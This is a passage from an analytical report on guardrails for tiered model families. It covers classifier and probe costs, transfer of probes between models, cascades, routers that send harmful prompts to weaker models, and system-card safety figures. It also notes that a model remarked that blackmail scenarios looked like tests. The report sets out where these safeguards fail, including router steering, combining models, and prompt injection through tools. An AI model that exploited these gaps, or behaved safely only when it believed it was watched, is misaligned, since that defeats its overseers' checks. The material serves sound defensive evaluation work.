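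The team compared four systems. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack obtained answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Model it protected | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
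| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then larger text classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, we would expect about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but would still see one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and payments also changed between some of the tests. Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

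The systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this hardly affects the comparison because a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. An experiment by Sharma and colleagues supports this. On a sample of prompts from the first outside test, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. But the attackers had often reworded the questions to get past the classifiers, so many of their prompts were poor tests of the model's own refusals. Neither paper compares the same classifiers on a flagship model and a smaller model from the same family.

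The final system would take more work to move to another tier than the 2025 classifiers would. Its probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For that traffic, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the text classifier's. Another model would need a new probe, and probably new thresholds and weights. The text classifier checks only what the probe sends it, so if a poor probe sent on only 80% of harmful conversations, the whole system could catch at most 80%.

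### Moving a probe to another model

The easiest case is a new model trained from the old one, with the same size and structure. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models, which had learned to predict text but not to chat. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation. He measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 on the base models, and their scores on the successors differed from their base-model scores by at most 0.027.

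The result is somewhat surprising because the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors. The size of the turn did not predict how well a probe worked, so a developer should test the probe itself instead of comparing directions. Varshney's objection to cosine similarity as evidence, described earlier, supports the same conclusion.

AUC only measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. A guardrail also needs a threshold, and thresholds were much less reliable. Tsatsos set one that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in his training set, but it caught only 19% to 34% of those from another collection. At their default threshold, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% when applied to the distilled models. A provider that checked only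 the AUC could miss this rise in false alarms. The probes were trained on only 450 prompts, far fewer than a commercial classifier would have, so these rates are weak evidence of how a production system would perform.

Moving a probe to a model of a different size or make requires a translation. A developer can run the same ordinary texts through models A and B and fit a matrix M that predicts A's activations from B's, so that h_A ≈ M h_B plus a constant. The score of A's probe is then roughly:

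w_A · (M h_B) = (Mᵀ w_A) · h_B

The translated weights for model B are therefore Mᵀ w_A. The constant changes every score by the same amount, so it affects the threshold but not the ranking.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, translated probes between a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model of 8B to 12B parameters, using maps fitted on 12,800 unlabelled texts. The translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probes. They detected truthfulness and sentiment, so the result may not hold for probes that detect harmful content.

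Even a loss of this size could make a guardrail miss many more harmful requests. Suppose a model's own probe has an AUC of 0.97, which is 0.47 above chance. A translated probe that keeps 85% of that margin has an AUC of 0.90. If the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, and the provider accepts false alarms on one in a thousand harmless requests, the original probe catches about 33% of harmful requests and the translated one about 10%. A translated probe is probably more useful as a starting point than as a replacement for a fitted one.

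Researchers have also transferred steering directions, which change a model's behavior when added to its activations, between models. Sadeghi and Becker found that the translated directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect, usually less than the probes did. Within a single family, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports steering an 8B Llama model with directions from the 1B and 3B versions. In most cases, the results showed similar trends to those from the 8B model's own directions. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports transferring directions between the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 to change the language of the replies. It also reports transferring probes, but only between two models of 70 and 160 million parameters.

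*VERS* (2026) covers the widest range of model sizes. It tested a direction that makes a 1.7B Qwen3 model express less doubt while reasoning. The direction had the same effect on every larger Qwen3 model tested, up to a 235B mixture-of-experts model, although the researchers had to tune its strength for each. A more complex tool, which describes a model's activations in words and rebuilds them from the description, transferred less well. It recovered 63% of the variation in the small model's activations but only 33% to 39% in two larger models. None of these experiments within model families tested a detector of harmful requests.

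*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) gives less encouraging results. Its probes classify answers instead of requests, and their weights in four model families were almost unrelated, with cosine similarities below 0.02. Translating a probe between families might still be possible, because two models can represent harm equally well in different coordinates. More relevantly, probes trained on chat models reached AUCs of only about 0.70 and 0.72 on the corresponding base models, whereas Tsatsos transferred probes from base to chat model with almost no loss. A provider therefore cannot assume that a probe will work on every model related to the one it was trained on.

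### Calling the expensive classifier only when it helps

In Anthropic's final system, the lightweight classifier escalates whatever it finds suspicious. A method that McKenzie and colleagues published in 2025 instead ranks each batch of requests by how uncertain its lightweight classifier, a probe, is about them, and sends a fixed number of the most uncertain to a large model. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, object that the probe's uncertainty does not show whether the large model would do better. In one of their examples, the probe correctly rated a report on a wrist scan as low-stakes, but the uncertainty rule sent it to the large model, which rated it incorrectly.

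Their method trains a second probe to predict when the expert will help:

1. Train a safety probe on the model's activations.
2. Run the probe and the expert on labelled examples. For each, subtract the probability the probe gave the correct label from the probability the expert gave it. For the wrist scan this is about 0 − 0.95 = −0.95, so calling the expert does harm.
3. Train a second probe, on the same activations, to predict this difference for new requests.
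4. List 100 possible thresholds for the second probe. On fresh data, estimate how often each would call the expert and how accurate the system would be, and drop any threshold that another one matches or beats on both counts.
5. On more fresh data, test the remaining thresholds, starting with the one that calls the expert least. Stop at the first one that fails.
6. Of the thresholds that passed, use the one with the best accuracy in step 4.

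In use, the safety probe scores every request. If the second probe's prediction is above the threshold, the expert's score replaces the safety probe's.

The test in step 5 provides the guarantee. Suppose the provider wants to call the expert on at most 30% of requests, and accepts a 10% risk of choosing a threshold that breaks this limit. With 500 test requests, a threshold that calls the expert 135 times passes, because a true rate of 30% would produce so few calls only about 8% of the time. A threshold that calls it 140 times fails, because that would happen about 18% of the time. In general, for a limit α and an accepted risk δ:

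P(true share of requests sent to the expert ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Pona and colleagues checked this on 500 random splits of their data with the same 30% limit and 10% risk. The full method broke the limit in 3% of splits with a strong expert and 4% with a weak one. It can also guarantee accuracy instead of the limit. With a target of 80% accuracy, it fell short in 5.6% of splits, versus 43.6% for a simpler method that used the measured accuracy without a test. But in about a third of splits, the full method found no threshold it could certify.

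The guarantee assumes that future requests are drawn independently from the same distribution as the test requests. An attacker who keeps trying variations of whatever worked last breaks this assumption, and so does a router that starts sending a different mix of requests to a tier. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy over all requests. The study used balanced test sets, but if only one real request in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. A provider would need a guarantee on the share of harmful requests caught, which requires many harmful examples.

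The experiments used a 1B Llama model and labels for whether a conversation was high-stakes, which is related to harm but not the same. When the method could call the expert, Gemma 3 27B, on at most 35% of requests, it was 2.8 points more accurate than ranking by uncertainty. When the expert was the 1B model itself, which was usually worse than the probe, the method called it on only about 35% of requests even when the limit was 80%. A provider would have to repeat all six steps to use the method on another tier, because both probes read the activations of one particular model.

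### Judging a prompt by small models' answers

A classifier that reads only the prompt can miss a well-disguised attack, while one that reads the answer can't run until the large model has written it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a tiny model of about 130 million parameters first writes 20 draft answers to each prompt. Meta's text classifier Llama Guard 2 then judges each draft. If it finds more than 15% of them unsafe (at least four of the 20), the system blocks the prompt. Otherwise the large model answers, and the user never sees the drafts.

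This defence relies on jailbreaks carrying over from large models to small ones, which Angell and colleagues also found for strong jailbreaks between similar models. The carry-over need not be reliable, because harmless prompts almost never led to an unsafe draft, so even a few unsafe drafts among 20 were a warning. A simpler explanation for the unsafe drafts is that very small models may write unsafe text in response to almost any harmful request, whether or not the jailbreak works on them. The study compared jailbreaks with ordinary questions, and this comparison does not separate the two explanations, but the defence could work under either one.

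With the better of two draft models, the system missed 32% fewer attacks on average than Llama Guard 2 did when reading only the prompt, and 17% fewer than it did when reading the large model's answer. The 17% figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 45 points, and the advantage was consistent only for Llama 3 70B, one of three large models tested. The system took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to block an attack, while waiting for a complete answer could take 334 seconds or more on the slowest model. Anthropic's classifiers read an answer as the model writes it, so the time saved over such a system would be smaller.

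Cai and colleagues report 98% accuracy on harmless prompts, the same as for Llama Guard 2 alone. That means blocking one harmless prompt in 50, while Anthropic's final system refused about one request in 2,000. The test prompts were ordinary, so accuracy might be lower on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### The same classifier on different traffic

Even a classifier that works equally well on two models can give very different results on two tiers, because the tiers receive different requests. Suppose it catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. This is what it does with a million requests on each of two tiers:

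| | 1 request in 10,000 is harmful | 1 request in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 950 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 1,000 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 9% | 49% |

The last row divides the number of harmful requests caught by the total number of flags, which gives 95 / 1,095 for the first tier and 950 / 1,949 for the second. About ten of every eleven users flagged on the first tier did nothing wrong. A provider that suspended accounts after a few flags would mostly punish innocent people on the first tier and would be right about half the time on the second.

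The false-alarm rate can differ between tiers too. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions, so a flagship model popular with scientists might have a higher rate. If that rate were 0.5% instead of 0.1%, fewer than 2% of flags on the first tier would be correct.

A drop in the share of harmful requests caught is much harder to notice. If the classifier caught only 80% on a cheaper model, the share of first-tier flags that are correct would fall only from about 9% to 7%, but missed harmful requests would rise from 5 to 20 per million. Reviewing flagged conversations would not reveal this drop, so the provider has to run known harmful requests through the cheaper tier and count how many the classifier misses.

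### One guardrail for every tier

The main argument for a shared text classifier is that it applies the same rules to everyone. When the provider learns of a new danger, it can protect every tier by updating one constitution and retraining one classifier. The classifier also doesn't depend on how well the cheaper model refuses, which matters most for models that distillation or quantization has weakened. One thoroughly tested classifier may well be better than several that each get less attention.

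On the other hand, an attack that gets past a shared classifier gets past it on every tier, leaving only each model's own refusals to stop it. Experiments by Chang and colleagues showed that different jailbreaks work best on different models, but a shared classifier has no such variation across tiers.

A shared threshold is also a weakness, because developers tune it on particular data. Cai and colleagues provide a little evidence on how one classifier handles several models. Llama Guard 2 accepted 98% or 99% of harmless exchanges whichever of the three large models had answered. Its success against attacks seems to have varied more, since the draft-model system consistently beat it on only one of the three models. The attacks also differed for each model, so the variation may not come from differences in the models' answers.

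A provider can also combine the two designs by using one text classifier for all tiers and a separate probe for each model. Cunningham and colleagues found that errors were less correlated between a probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers, and that averaging the probe's and classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone. Their probe used Claude Sonnet 4's activations, so a provider would have to check that the combination works as well on a smaller model. Running the probes would add almost no compute, but the provider would have to fit and test a new one for each model it serves.

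## How routers and cascades change failure rates

A tiered product has several failure rates, and which one applies to a user depends on how far that user can influence the choice of model. Suppose the flagship gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful prompts, the small model to 10%, and a router sends 80% of traffic to the small model. If the router treats harmful prompts like any others, the average failure rate is:

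0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%

A user who can get the small model on demand, perhaps by choosing it from a menu, gets its full 10% failure rate. A user who can try every prompt on both models succeeds if either one fails. If their failures are independent, that happens on 1 − (0.90 × 0.99) = 10.9% of prompts, compared with the 1% that a test of the flagship alone would give.

Overlap between the models' failures affects only the user who tries both. If the small model fails on every prompt that defeats the flagship, trying both leaves the failure rate at 10%. If the two never fail on the same prompt, the rate is 11%. The range is narrow because the flagship adds at most one percentage point. With five models that each fail on 10% of prompts, the rate is 10% if they all fail on the same prompts, 41% if their failures are independent, and 50% if no two fail on the same prompt. The high correlations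 that Chang and colleagues found between related models suggest that a real family would be nearer the bottom of that range.

The small model's failure rate matters more. In *SafeTune* (2026), the failure rates of four models with 0.8 to 1.5 billion parameters ranged from 5.8% to 74.5%, which would put the product's average anywhere from about 5% to 60%.

A shared guardrail lowers all these figures, but the size of the reduction depends on whether it works equally well on both tiers. The table assumes that failures are independent.

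| | No guardrail | Guardrail stops 90% of harmful answers on both tiers | Guardrail stops 95% on the flagship, 80% on the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Average over all traffic | 8.2% | 0.82% | 1.61% |
| User who gets the small model | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| User who tries both | 10.9% | 1.1% | 2.05% |

The small model is still ten times as likely to fail as the flagship with equal protection, and 40 times as likely with the unequal protection in the last column. When someone already knows how to get past the guardrail, every tier fails at its first-column rate. Providers may also let the guardrail vary. Microsoft applies a default filter to all the models it hosts except audio models, but customers can configure it separately for each deployment.

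The 8.2% average also assumes that the router doesn't take harmfulness into account. The average would be 9.6% if the router sent 95% of harmful prompts to the small model, and 5.5% if it sent half. An ideal router would send each harmful prompt to a model that refuses it, and would fail only when both models fail. That would happen on 0.1% of harmful prompts if the models' failures are independent, and on 1% if they overlap completely. Overlap therefore limits both what a user can gain by trying both models and what a router can gain by choosing between them.

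### Why a cascade can stop at a harmful answer

A cascade's scorer usually rates the smaller model's answer for quality, not harm. It can therefore accept an answer that gives clear, accurate instructions for a fraud, in which case the request never reaches the flagship model.

Refusals cause a different problem. A scorer that looks for useful answers may treat a refusal as a failed attempt and pass the prompt to the flagship, which might answer it. The cascade then retries the prompt on a second model, as a determined user would. These are the failure rates for the same two models, if their failures are independent and the scorer accepts either 90% of the small model's harmful answers or none:

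| Harmful answers the scorer accepts | Refusals the scorer accepts | Failure rate of the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | all | 9.0% |
| 90% | none | 9.9% |
| none | all | 0.1% |

The 90% is an assumption, but the last row shows how much a cascade could gain from a scorer that recognized harm. The gain would be smaller if the two models' failures overlapped. If the small model failed on every prompt that defeats the flagship, the last figure would be 1%, the same as for the flagship alone.

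*When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) reports that attackers who manipulate prompts can greatly increase the success of jailbreaks against a cascade, along with the cascade's errors and running costs.

### Does a weak model's harmful answer matter less?

These rates count every harmful answer equally, although a small model's answer may be less useful to someone who wants to cause harm. How much less depends on the kind of harm. Suppose the request is for difficult weapons chemistry, and 5% of the small model's harmful answers would work, compared with 90% of the flagship's. The small model then gives working help on 10% × 5% = 0.5% of such prompts and the flagship on 1% × 90% = 0.9%, so the flagship is more dangerous for these requests even though it fails a tenth as often.

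Both models write well enough to produce a threatening message to a former partner, and the same is true of much fraud, harassment and misinformation. If 95% of their harmful answers to such requests are usable, the small model gives usable help on 9.5% of prompts and the flagship on 0.95%. In Pal's tests, a 7B model complied with fraud requests far more often than with requests about weapons of mass destruction, so small models may fail most often on harmful requests that take the least skill to answer.

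Low capability can also cause harm directly. A model that gives a school technician wrong advice about storing acids is dangerous, and a clumsy reply may leave a person in a mental health crisis worse off than a skilled one would. A provider could therefore use a small model's low capability to justify lighter protection only against harms that need expertise, and this argument weakens as small models improve.

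It also assumes that people use one model at a time. Many harmful projects combine difficult work that is harmless in itself with easy work that is plainly malicious. A capable model may have no reason to refuse the difficult part, and a weak model may be good enough for the rest. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that one such pair succeeded at a harmful coding task 43% of the time, compared with about 3% or less for either model alone.

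Testing each tier separately would miss this risk, because the flagship's contribution looks harmless. The experiment used older models from different companies, and GPT-4 judged the results, so the figure does not apply directly to a current product. Stricter refusals on a provider's cheap tier would stop people who use only that provider's product, but not someone with the skill to combine models, who can also download a permissive one.

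### Where routers send harmful prompts

Routers can send most harmful prompts to the weaker model even when nobody tries to manipulate the router. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested three of the open-source routers that Ong and colleagues had trained on preference votes, and two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock. The test included 50 plain harmful requests and 50 very simple arithmetic problems.

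| Router | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model | Simple arithmetic sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization (scores how well each model suits a request) | 4% | 100% |
| BERT (a small text classifier) | 8% | 98% |
| Classifier built from Llama 3 8B | 48% | 100% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |
| Bedrock, choosing between Llama 3 8B and 70B | 69.3% | 70% |
| Bedrock, choosing between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 64% |

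The open-source routers sent nearly all the trivial arithmetic to the expensive model, which suggests that they react more to a request's subject than to its difficulty. In the safety test, the strong model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused all the plain harmful requests, and the weak model, Mistral 7B, answered all of them. The system's failure rate was therefore the share of requests sent to Mistral, which was 96% with matrix factorization, 92% with BERT and 52% with the Llama classifier, all worse than choosing between the two models at random.

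Training routers on preference votes may have caused this. When a strong model refuses a harmful request and a weak one answers it, the user may well vote for the answer, and a router trained on such votes would learn to prefer the more permissive model. Kassem and colleagues' evidence for this is mixed. Of the 48 harmful requests that the matrix factorization router sent to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in its training data. But they also describe such examples as mostly favoring the strong model.

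With only 50 prompts, the gap between 4% and 8% is two requests. The 69.3% figure cannot come from 50 prompts, because 69.3% of 50 is not a whole number. All the open-source results also depend on the threshold, which a provider could set to favor the strong model. Mistral 7B is an extreme example of a weak model that rarely refuses. Sending 90% of harmful requests to Claude 3 Haiku may have done much less harm, but the study did not measure how often Haiku answered them.

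Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *RerouteGuard*. They tested four routers from the same open-source project on 250 harmful prompts, consisting of 50 questions each asked plainly and in four jailbreak forms. They set each router's threshold at its median score on these prompts, so that the lower-scoring half went to the weak model. The matrix factorization router's median was 0.10 on the harmful prompts, compared with 0.16 to 0.26 on three ordinary test sets. BERT's was 0.42, compared with 0.51 to 0.59. If the thresholds had been set at the medians for ordinary prompts, both routers would have sent more than half of the harmful prompts to the weak model. The other two routers did not show this pattern.

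The study's results also let us check the averaging at the start of this section. The study lists a score of 76.0 for the weak model, Mixtral-8x7B, and 10.4 for the strong one, GPT-4o. The table gives no unit, but the scores fit percentages of harmful answers, since 76% of 250 is exactly 190 and 10.4% is exactly 26. Sending half the prompts to each model at random would give an average failure rate of 43.2%. The four routers had rates of 40.4% to 45.2%, so which prompts they sent to each model made hardly any difference beyond the share each model received.

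### Detecting attempts to steer a router

If a user can steer a router, the failure rate should be close to the weak model's. Zhang and colleagues found this for the router that was easiest to manipulate, whose failure rate rose from 42.8% to as much as 73.4%. The other routers were harder to steer, and some attempts sent more prompts to the strong model instead. The evidence for commercial products is much weaker. Adversa AI, a security vendor, claims in *PROMISQROUTE* (2025) that users could steer ChatGPT's GPT-5 router to less safe models, but this claim lacks independent verification.

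Zhang and colleagues built a detector that checks each request before the router sees it. They trained it to tell whether two requests were of the same kind, ordinary or manipulated. It compares each new request with four ordinary ones and blocks it if more than half of the pairs do not match. The detector caught nearly all manipulated requests of the types it had trained on and took about 0.009 seconds per request. Using a majority vote among the four routers instead stopped almost none of the manipulation.

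The results are weaker evidence about safety than they appear, because the tests did not cover harmful prompts steered to the weak model. They tested the defense against attempts to send simple, harmless questions to the expensive model, which wastes the provider's money. Attackers who had full access to the router's internals and also optimized against the detector still succeeded 26% to 32% of the time.

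The detector also wrongly flagged about 4% of a set of difficult but harmless questions, far more than the share of real requests that Anthropic's final guardrail refused. A provider worried mainly about safety could send flagged requests to the flagship instead of blocking them, so that users would still get an answer after a false alarm, though at a higher cost to the provider. But anyone who wanted to run up the provider's costs could then do so by triggering the detector. A detector of manipulation also doesn't help when the router sends a plain harmful request to the weak model without having been manipulated.

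### Can a router be safer than the best single model?

A router could in principle improve safety if different models fail on different prompts. Researchers usually test this by comparing the router with the best single model available. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) show in *False Floors* that the result can depend on how researchers choose that model.

Suppose two models each fail on 10% of harmful prompts in the long run. On a test of 100 prompts, one happens to fail 8 times and the other 12. A researcher who picks the better model after seeing the results will report a failure rate of 8%, but a provider has to pick before the prompts arrive and can expect 10%. A router that fails 9 times on the same test therefore looks worse than the better model, although it did better than the provider could have expected from either one.

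The distortion grows when the test covers new kinds of harm. One model may be safest on the fraud and hacking prompts that the provider used to choose it, while another is safest on the copyright prompts in the test. Someone who picks the safest model after seeing the test results will always pick the second, but the provider would have had no reason to choose it beforehand.

Bhatti and Vaddina measured this with published results from HELM Safety, a public set of safety tests. They used 393 harmful requests in seven categories and answers from 44 models, and counted an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges did. Their router predicted from the text of a request how likely each model was to answer harmfully, and chose the one with the lowest score. They trained it on some categories and tested it on others, using random groups of two, three or five models and then all 44. These are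 the average rates of harmful answers:

| Models to choose from | Best single model, chosen with hindsight | Best single model, chosen in advance | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

In every comparison, routing produced more harmful answers than using the model chosen in hindsight, but fewer than using the one chosen in advance. With 44 models, no router could have beaten the model chosen in hindsight, because in each part of the test at least one model gave no harmful answers.

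The router's wins are less impressive than they look, because it rarely made different choices for different requests. Its score for each model combined two predictions:

score = λ × predicted harm on this request + (1 − λ) × average predicted harm

At λ = 1 the router chooses a model for each request separately, and at λ = 0 it always uses the same model. With three or more models, tuning on the training data always set λ to 0, so the gains came from a slightly better way of picking one model for all requests. In the median case, the router did exactly as well as the model chosen in advance.

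When the training and test prompts came from the same categories, choosing a model with hindsight improved results by only 0.3 to 3 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 for new categories. Here the router did choose between models, and it beat the hindsight choice by 1.5 to 3.6 points on average. Safety routing could therefore help a provider with stable traffic, but it would help much less against new kinds of misuse, when the provider most needs protection.

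The size of the effect is uncertain. Excluding copyright requests, which were 100 of the 393, reduced the extra loss from new categories for pairs of models from 4.1 points to 1.1. With all 44 models, the advantage of choosing with hindsight was 11.3 points under the two judges' combined verdict but only 1.2 under one judge alone. The effect passed the study's planned statistical test on three of seven sets of safety data. Its direction is certain because choosing with hindsight can never make the comparison model look worse.

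The study also used AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey prompt injections encountered while using tools. Choosing a model with hindsight would have gained 0.3 to 0.4 points on familiar groups of tasks and 2.7 to 2.8 on new ones. Even a perfect router that picked a model before the agent started would have reduced harm by only one or two points. One model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already failed on just 0.2% of the scenarios, so there was little room for improvement. A real router also receives only the user's request, before the hostile instructions arrive in a web page or file. Bhatti and Vaddina acknowledge that they cannot tell from these data how much routing would help if several models had different weaknesses.

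Cascades did little better in the same study. Thirteen of them caused less harm than the comparison at the same planned budget without performing worse on users' tasks. In twelve of these, the saving came from using a cheap model. Escalation accounted for the improvement in only one, where it cut harm by 5.7 points.

A router that minimizes only harm may also pick a model that refuses too much. Of the 44 models, the least harmful one refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A provider that adopted this model would improve its safety score partly by turning away people like the technician with the chemistry inventory.

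### Routing by severity

A provider may need a router only to preserve most of the flagship's safety, not exceed it, while a cheaper model handles ordinary requests. To do that, the router just has to recognize that a request might be dangerous, without predicting which model will fail on it.

Suppose the router in the opening example flags 90% of harmful prompts, sends them to the flagship, and splits the remaining traffic as before. The failure rate falls from 8.2% to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8.2% = 1.7%. If the router also wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts, the flagship's share of harmless traffic rises from 20% to 24%. These false alarms raise the provider's costs, but users still get answers.

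Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a general framework for such decisions. A lightweight first step estimates how serious a mistake would be and whether the request needs current information or would trigger an irreversible action. The system then chooses a small model, a large one or a tool. It can still escalate after a model has answered, for example if a checking program gives an uncertain result or the sources conflict. Unlike in an ordinary cascade, a fluent answer is not enough to stop the process.

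The framework first sets limits, then compares costs. If all amounts are in dollars, the net value of a system per request is:

net value = value of correct answers − (computing + retries + human review + Σ pₖLₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability of failure type k, such as a mistaken refund, and Lₖ is the loss it causes. Severe harms each have a maximum probability instead of a term in the sum, and the provider must reject any system that exceeds that limit, however much money it saves. If the limit for dangerous medical advice is one in 100,000 requests, the provider cannot use a cheaper routing policy that leads to such advice once in 10,000. If the sum included this harm, enough small savings could outweigh it.

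*RADE* proposes an approach but reports no experiments showing that it works. The router would have to recognize severe requests reliably, which is as hard as building a good guardrail classifier. Sending every dangerous request to the flagship could also make some failures more likely. In the weapons chemistry example, the flagship gave working help on 0.9% of prompts and the small model on 0.5%, so the small model would be the safer choice for that request, although the flagship would be safer for the threatening message.

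The limits on severe harm are also hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 requests, a provider would need about 300,000 representative test requests with no failures. Changing the router changes which model answers which request, so the provider could not assume the result still held.

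## What developers report about the models in one family

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what protections they added. They can run comparisons that outsiders can't, because they can switch off their guardrail classifiers and draw test prompts from real conversations. Their system cards are often the only public record of which classifiers run on which model.

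The cards are also self-reported. The developer chooses the tests, defines what counts as unsafe, usually grades the answers with its own software, and decides which results to publish. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's cards lack much of what Anthropic includes. A result missing from a card therefore doesn't mean that nobody ran the test.

OpenAI built the main test in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) from conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so a score of 94% does not mean that 6% of real answers are unsafe. OpenAI gave every model the same hard prompts, which makes comparisons between models more useful than any single score. It ran these tests with its guardrails off. The scores therefore measure only safety training, and would be the same even if one model had no classifiers.

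Models can also behave well because they recognize a test. In one set of tests, Anthropic gave its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 a chance to commit blackmail or frame someone for a crime, and the model often remarked that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic therefore withheld the full results, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 as a family of three models. Sol was the flagship, Terra cost less, and Luna was the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous abilities. High in biology and chemistry means that a model could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon.

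These are the shares of safe results in the main tests:

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 93.4% | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Extremism | 96.2% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Hate | 98.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 94.5% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Gore | 70.8% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Sexual content | 94.8% | 96.6% | 94.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
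| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 85.6% | 94.7% | 90.5% |
| Prompt injection through search and function calls | 91.0% | 94.6% | 89.7% |
| Avoiding overwriting a user's data | 83% | 81% | 73% |

Sol scored lowest in six of the first eight rows, which cover content that OpenAI's policies forbid. Most of these gaps are too small to show a real difference. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but the extremism scores are consistent with a set of 53 prompts, in which case Sol failed two and the other models failed one each. The gore scores are consistent with a set of 65, so Luna's 12-point deficit would come from eight prompts, which could also be chance. The gore category covers only graphic descriptions, not help with violence.

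Long conversations about self-harm, in which a simulated user adapted to the model's replies, show a larger gap in the cheaper models' favor. Sol, the flagship, did worst of the three models in this test, where the person at risk is the user. About 14% of its messages broke OpenAI's policy, compared with 5% of Terra's.

The last two rows concern agents. In the prompt injection test, hostile instructions arrived in the output of a tool such as a search engine. Terra, the middle model, did best, failing on 5.4% of these attacks, compared with 9.0% for Sol and 10.3% for Luna. In an easier test that placed the instructions in connected apps, all three models scored at least 99.9%. The data test planted a user's changes in the files an agent was working on and checked whether they survived. The smaller models scored lower on this test. A model has to notice the changes and keep track of them during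 a long job, so Luna's 73% probably reflects limited ability as much as poor safety training.

The models were almost equally safe on direct requests for dangerous knowledge. Each responded safely to between 94.3% and 95.0% of severe biology requests, and to at least 98.1% of prompts in both cybersecurity tests. OpenAI also ran a jailbreak test in which the attacker adapted over several turns, but it commented only on Sol's result, which was similar to GPT-5.5's.

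### The classifiers that Luna lacks

OpenAI's chapter on safeguards says that Sol, Terra and Luna all use a two-stage monitor like GPT-5's, with a fast topic classifier followed by a slower reasoning model. The monitor also covers cybersecurity. For Luna, the first stage is an updated version of the text classifier that OpenAI used with GPT-5.5 and earlier models. Sol and Terra have that classifier and also activation classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the second stage. OpenAI's opening summary mentions activation classifiers for Sol and Terra only, which could be misread to mean that Luna has no classifiers.

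Luna therefore has fewer chances to catch a dangerous conversation. Suppose each type of classifier misses 10% of dangerous conversations. If their mistakes are independent, 1% get past both classifiers on Sol, while 10% get past Luna's single classifier. Real classifiers tend to miss some of the same cases, so the true difference would be smaller.

On Sol and Terra, the activation classifiers also run while the model is writing, and can pause an answer in high-risk areas until a second check clears or blocks it. OpenAI attributes the differences in safeguards to the models' different capabilities, but does not explain why Luna lacks these classifiers. The computing power needed to run them is unlikely to be the main reason, since Cunningham and colleagues found that such probes add almost no computation. However, Luna would need its own classifier, because OpenAI trains and tunes them separately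 for each model.

OpenAI reports that the monitor caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases in a difficult test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. It gives one set of figures for the whole model family, so readers cannot tell whether the monitor catches fewer cases on Luna.

### Tests that OpenAI ran on Sol alone

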